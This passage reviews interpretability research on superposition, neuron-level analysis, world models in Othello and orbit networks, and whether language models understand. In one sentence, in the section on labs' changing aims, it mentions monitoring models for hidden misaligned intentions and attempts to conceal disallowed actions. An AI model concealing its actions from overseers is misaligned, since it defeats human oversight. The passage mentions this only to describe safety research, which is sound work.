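when the true count is n, and it is active if this exceeds its threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the feature is active for 11 neighbouring counts, and ten such features are enough to cover the circle. With a threshold of 0.99, it is active for only five counts, and covering the circle takes 20. The second set doesn't contain more concepts than the first.

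In the actual study, attention heads transform the curve to estimate how much room is left on the line. The computation uses the count as a continuous quantity, which is more abstract than any of the features that divide it up. The "sum near 92" feature in Claude's addition circuit may also be one part of a continuous quantity, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found that other models represent numbers on a helix. Separate features may still be a good description of concepts such as "Texas", which don't vary along a scale.

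### The return to neurons

Another response is to stop extracting features and study neurons again. The model's architecture fixes the number of neurons, so training a larger tool cannot split them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and traces circuits directly through the neurons.

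In many current models, a neuron has two inputs:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the normalised residual stream, and g and u are fixed directions. The first part acts as a gate, because SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The second part can be positive or negative. The neuron adds a · w to the residual stream, where w is another fixed direction, so the sign of a determines whether the neuron pushes the stream towards w or away from it. Researchers call these two signs the neuron's poles.

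Cammarata makes the broadest argument for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, which showed a car detector whose output seemed to spread over several dog neurons and presented this as superposition. Cammarata now thinks that interpretation was a mistake, because no later neuron recovers the car signal from that combination, and says no one seems to have published a second such circuit.

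InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated concepts.

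Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its original role a little at a time. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". The first and last look unrelated, but "diy" connects them.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, an earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The new estimate depends on how many weak activations researchers include and what they count as one job, and Cammarata describes it as a rough guide.

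*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that many neurons can respond to several concepts without superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a model represents one concept by activating two neurons equally and another by activating them with opposite signs. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, but there are only as many concepts as neurons. Superposition does require some neurons to respond to several concepts, so finding very few such neurons would be evidence against widespread superposition.

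### What the neuron studies measured

Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues), on 10 November 2026. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer contains many smaller networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts. This increased the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. They then traced what activates each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the others. One neuron's main mode was related to Colorado, but it also had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

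AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Another model used these descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

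Earlier research mostly examined what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, also examines what a neuron contributes to the output, using the Jacobian lens to translate its output direction into words. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

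In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron promotes "John" in answers about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. It makes the same contribution for unrelated inputs, which partly explains why some neurons seem to have several jobs. However, the neuron represents a name, not a person, so it can have one clear job without representing an abstract concept. The 1% figure also covers only concepts contributed at the same time, so a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

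### What the critics dispute

The most detailed criticism concerns how many neurons a model needs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons required per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number required rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three model families that don't use mixture-of-experts. So although larger models use a smaller fraction of their neurons, there are more neurons to interpret.

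The critics also found that Goodfire had left one part of the model untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. Including it raises the share of neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted similar tokens together. The critics haven't yet checked whether this is true of Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token is being processed. They also plan to test Cammarata's 90% estimate, which their first study does not address.

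The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail there. The post also says that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these results apply to those companies' unpublished architectures, but that at least some transfer is likely.

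### What would change for the earlier findings?

The strongest intervention results, such as the swap of Texas for California, don't depend on features being the right units, because researchers changed the activity of the original model. Some other results describe neurons directly, such as the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found.

Findings that rest on counts of features are more vulnerable. If researchers used neurons instead of transcoder features, they would have to measure the overlap between languages again, including the difference between Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model. Neurons would remove the effect of transcoder size from that comparison, but it could still mislead because larger language models may develop narrower neurons, as Cammarata's image models do. The share of neurons common to two languages could then fall even if the larger models share just as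 many concepts between those languages.

Researchers would also still need to group units by hand or with an algorithm. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. The CLT for Haiku has about 235 active features per token, while the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons to keep its loss within the limit. These figures come from different models and different standards of accuracy, and the neuron circuit for a particular task may be smaller. But they show why describing everything a model does would still require a higher level of description than individual neurons.

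Neurons already have some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. They also found that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining, which fits the evidence that later training often redirects existing mechanisms.

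### The laboratories change their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's new focus on problems that suit its strengths and directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. The team also wants to measure progress by testing methods on such problems.

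Interest in how networks work internally remains strong elsewhere. The Information reports that OpenAI has discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

Anthropic announced its own change in research priorities on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact, which is the approach behind attribution graphs. The team now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring models for unstated misaligned intentions and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, such as cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to conceal disallowed actions. The team continues its basic research,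 which now includes describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

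## Do abstract mechanisms amount to general understanding?

Circuit studies describe particular mechanisms, but much of the argument about language models concerns something broader: whether they understand what they write about. Getting from one to the other takes several steps:

1. On some prompts, the model uses a mechanism that is abstract by reasonable tests.
2. Using such a mechanism amounts to understanding the subject in question.
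3. The model relies on mechanisms of this kind for most of what it does.
4. Its successes therefore generally come from understanding, and should carry over to new problems.

There is good evidence that abstract mechanisms exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, uses one representation of France to answer questions about its capital, language and currency. Whether this counts as understanding depends partly on how understanding is defined. Case studies selected because they worked can't settle the empirical question of whether such mechanisms are typical.

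### Understanding as seeing connections

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in detail that some of these mechanisms do amount to understanding. They start from an idea many philosophers share, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect, and then distinguish levels of understanding by what a model connects.

| Level | What the model connects | Main example | Model studied |
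|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State of the world | Things and the facts about them | A record of the board during a game of Othello | A small transformer |
| Principled | Many facts and the rule behind them | A circuit for modular addition | A one-layer transformer |

The Golden Gate Bridge feature passes the tests of invariance and causal role. It responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages, and its strongest activations occur only when the bridge appears in the input. When researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

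This is enough to reject the view that language models only match surface patterns in text. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems intelligent because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. That machine would have no single internal state that represents the bridge in every language and affects its answers.

The case is weaker at the highest level. The models in the table get smaller as the claims get stronger, and the last one did only modular addition. For commercial models, Beckmann and Queloz cite circuits such as the one Claude uses for ordinary addition, but that circuit has no general rule for carrying. The mechanisms that let Llama 3.1 70B apply one pattern to arbitrary tokens are a better example of a large model applying a principle.

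Beckmann and Queloz also separate "crystallized" understanding, which a model acquires in training, from "fluid" understanding, which it forms when it meets a new kind of problem. They judged the models of the time to be weaker at the fluid kind. The puzzles given to Llama require a little fluid understanding, because the model has to work out from the prompt which pattern applies, but it had already learned how to do this in training.

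### The board inside Othello-GPT

The Othello network is the standard test case for world models. The term has no agreed definition, but it usually means an internal representation of how part of the world works. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale, proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, that ranks models of the world by the questions they can answer. The lowest is a table of memorised answers. A map of the solar system can also answer new questions about which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier.

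In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on the move lists of 20 million simulated games, and it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. It also did so in games with an opening that the researchers had left out of its training, along with the quarter of the game tree that follows from it.

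*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) explains why the first evidence that the network kept track of the board was unconvincing. Simple linear classifiers could not read the board from the network's activity. More powerful ones could, with about 98% accuracy, but they might have computed the board themselves from a record of the moves. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear classifiers reach 99.5% if they label squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When researchers changed the network's record of a square, it predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. Mitchell and several collaborators tried to refute this result and failed.

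In 2024, student researchers examined how Othello-GPT computes the board and found many rules that each cover a small area. One neuron, for example, follows this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to "yours". The students proposed that the network adds up many such rules instead of applying one rule to every line. If so, Othello-GPT, like Claude's addition circuit, reaches an abstract result piecemeal.

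Mitchell calls such a collection a "bag of heuristics" and doubts that it would adapt to a ten-by-ten board. But the network's vocabulary contains only the squares of the ordinary board, so it could not output the new ones even if it had learned the rule perfectly.

In February 2025, Mitchell concluded more broadly that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models was still missing. Quanta Magazine took a similar view that September, disagreeing with prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. Both assessments came before the 2026 experiments on shared concepts.

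### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Someone who understands a subject can usually learn new things about it from a few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on this idea. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. On unseen systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

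Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned the mechanics behind the orbits. In Newtonian mechanics, the planets' next positions follow from their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of these quantities, fine-tuned the model separately on each, and compared its predictions on new cases. The model often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

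They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which should follow

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. In five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, and three of them did not include the distance at all. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the task was feasible.

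The search returns a formula even when predictions follow no simple law, so the five formulas are weak evidence that the model had five separate laws of force. They are still good evidence that it had no consistent law.

Vafa and colleagues ran a related test on Othello with five types of network, including transformers. They gave random yes-or-no labels to board positions, fine-tuned each network on 100 examples, and measured

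respecting state = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards).

Both measures are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that uses the board should score well on both. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict legal moves had therefore not made the network more likely to generalise by board position.

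Pretraining had still taught the transformer something useful. After fine-tuning on the question of which player had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. When it made errors, it tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. That is also an abstraction, but one suited to predicting the next move. By the five tests, the board representation in Othello networks has a causal role but does poorly on reuse.

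*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) replies directly to the orbit result. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so their network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. According to the reply, the network never fully learned this map of space. The reply identifies biases a network needs to learn Newton's model, including spatial smoothness and stability. It also reports that a transformer with a long context learned a model like Kepler's, which describes the shape of the whole orbit, while one with a short context learned a Newtonian model based on local forces.

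The original failure therefore depends on the training set-up and isn't an inherent limit of transformers. The network may even have had a general description of orbits that a test for forces could not detect. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only for a world model specified in advance. But the reply also supports their main point, since networks can predict the same orbits in quite different ways.

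All these networks were small and specialised. Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five solar systems. Each model received 450 positions with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. This is weak evidence about understanding in current models, because the test was small, the models are more than a year old, and a model could know the law of gravity but fail to recognise unlabelled numbers as forces.

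### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks with the same outputs but very different internal representations. Each network takes the position of a pixel and gives its colour, so the network's entire behaviour is a single picture. The activity of each neuron can also be drawn as a picture.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked, and one line of descent led to a skull. The researchers converted that network into standard layers. They then took a second network with the same architecture and new random weights, and trained it to draw the same skull by the usual method, stochastic gradient descent. The two networks' pictures looked identical.

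The evolved network's internal representation was symmetrical from early on, and changing some single weights had clear effects, such as opening the mouth or closing one eye. The trained network showed no symmetry until its last layer, and changing its weights distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call its representation fractured, because it builds one concept in separate pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect one another. They worry that large language models may have similar representations.

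*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can match on all observed data and still differ under intervention, which is a good reason to look inside models. It is less clear how closely the skull network resembles a language model. The skull network was trained on one picture, so learning that skulls in general are symmetrical would not have improved its results, whereas a language model is trained on the same concept in many settings.

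The evidence from language models is thinner. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but always answered 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed to do the same with words in a sentence. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use separate mechanisms for the same operation. But a single mechanism could also produce these errors if it sometimes received the wrong input. Kumar and colleagues accept that GPT-4, which adds the animals correctly, may use a single mechanism for counting.

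Interventions test this more directly, and the results differ from concept to concept. In Sonnet 4.5, "France" behaved like a unified concept, but the model seems to represent a passage's language separately for answering questions and for writing.

### From performance to mechanism

By late 2026, AI models had proved theorems that had been open for decades. What needs explaining is which mechanisms produce such performance.

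Kumar and colleagues expected fractured representations to do the most harm at the frontiers of knowledge, where training data are scarce, by making models clumsy with new material. In mathematics, the proofs are evidence against the predicted clumsiness. They don't show whether the models' representations are unified, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how the model found it.

The proofs rule out the simplest sceptical explanation, memorisation, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written. It must at least have combined known ideas in a new way. The model might apply a few deep principles, or it might have a vast stock of narrower techniques and try many combinations until one works. Trying many combinations suits mathematics especially well, because a proof checker can reject failed attempts.

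In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Mitchell acknowledges that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing problems, but argues that robustness can't be judged from accuracy alone. In one study, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school maths problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse. That study is from 2025, so it is not evidence about the best current models.

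A system can also be right for the wrong reasons. Mitchell's example is a network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly because photographs of malignant ones more often included a ruler. A proof is better evidence of understanding than a label like "malignant", because it sets out reasons that others can check. But those reasons justify the theorem and may not describe how the model found it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it did addition, it described the method taught in school, although it had used a different one.

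Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku can't establish how newer models prove theorems. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, the prompts are short, and each graph explains the choice of a single token. A long proof involves thousands of such choices, and a model can reread its earlier steps as it writes. Some of its generality may therefore lie in how it uses its own text, which a graph of a single token would not show.

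### General routes and shortcuts together

A model often understands something and uses a trick at the same time, so asking which of the two it does is often a false choice. Claude gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, and also by a direct shortcut that runs alongside. When it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words such as "sport" promote sports in general, while the name promotes basketball. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, with little central control over which one prevails.

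Suppose, for example, that a model has a general route that raises the right answer's score by 2 and a shortcut that raises the score of one answer, right or wrong, by 3. On a familiar question, both raise the right answer, which scores 5. On an unfamiliar one, the shortcut raises a wrong answer, which wins by 3 to 2. The general route added the same 2 points to the right answer both times, so we can't infer from the mistake that the model lacks this route, or from the earlier success that the model relied on it.

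Something similar happens with logical arguments. Beckmann and Queloz describe research that found a circuit for correctly processing the form of a syllogism, but mechanisms that respond to the syllogism's content can outweigh this circuit. A model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit.

Merullo and colleagues separated the two kinds of mechanism across a whole model by measuring how much small changes to its weights raised its average error over many inputs. Changing weights that many tasks share affects this average much more than changing weights that matter only for particular cases. Removing the case-specific weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and the recall of facts without a source text, but largely preserved logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied text. Gurnee and colleagues saw roughly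 the reverse when they removed the most active J-space directions. Two-step reasoning collapsed, but most ordinary text prediction survived. The studies used different methods, but both suggest that a model's general and special-purpose mechanisms are partly separable.

Mixing abstract mechanisms with rules of thumb doesn't by itself rule out understanding, since people use rules of thumb too. Beckmann and Queloz argue that people differ from models because they can override these rules and look for simpler principles that explain more. They conclude that a model's broad success doesn't justify the trust we would give a person with the same record, because we can't tell from that success which mechanisms produced it.

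Mitchell suspects that people form abstractions partly because limited memory and energy prevent them from learning enormous numbers of specific rules. Results from small networks fit this idea. The modular addition network learned its general method only when training penalised large weights. In Li and Webb's experiments with two pattern rules, transformers treated the rule as separate from the tokens only when the vocabulary was large.
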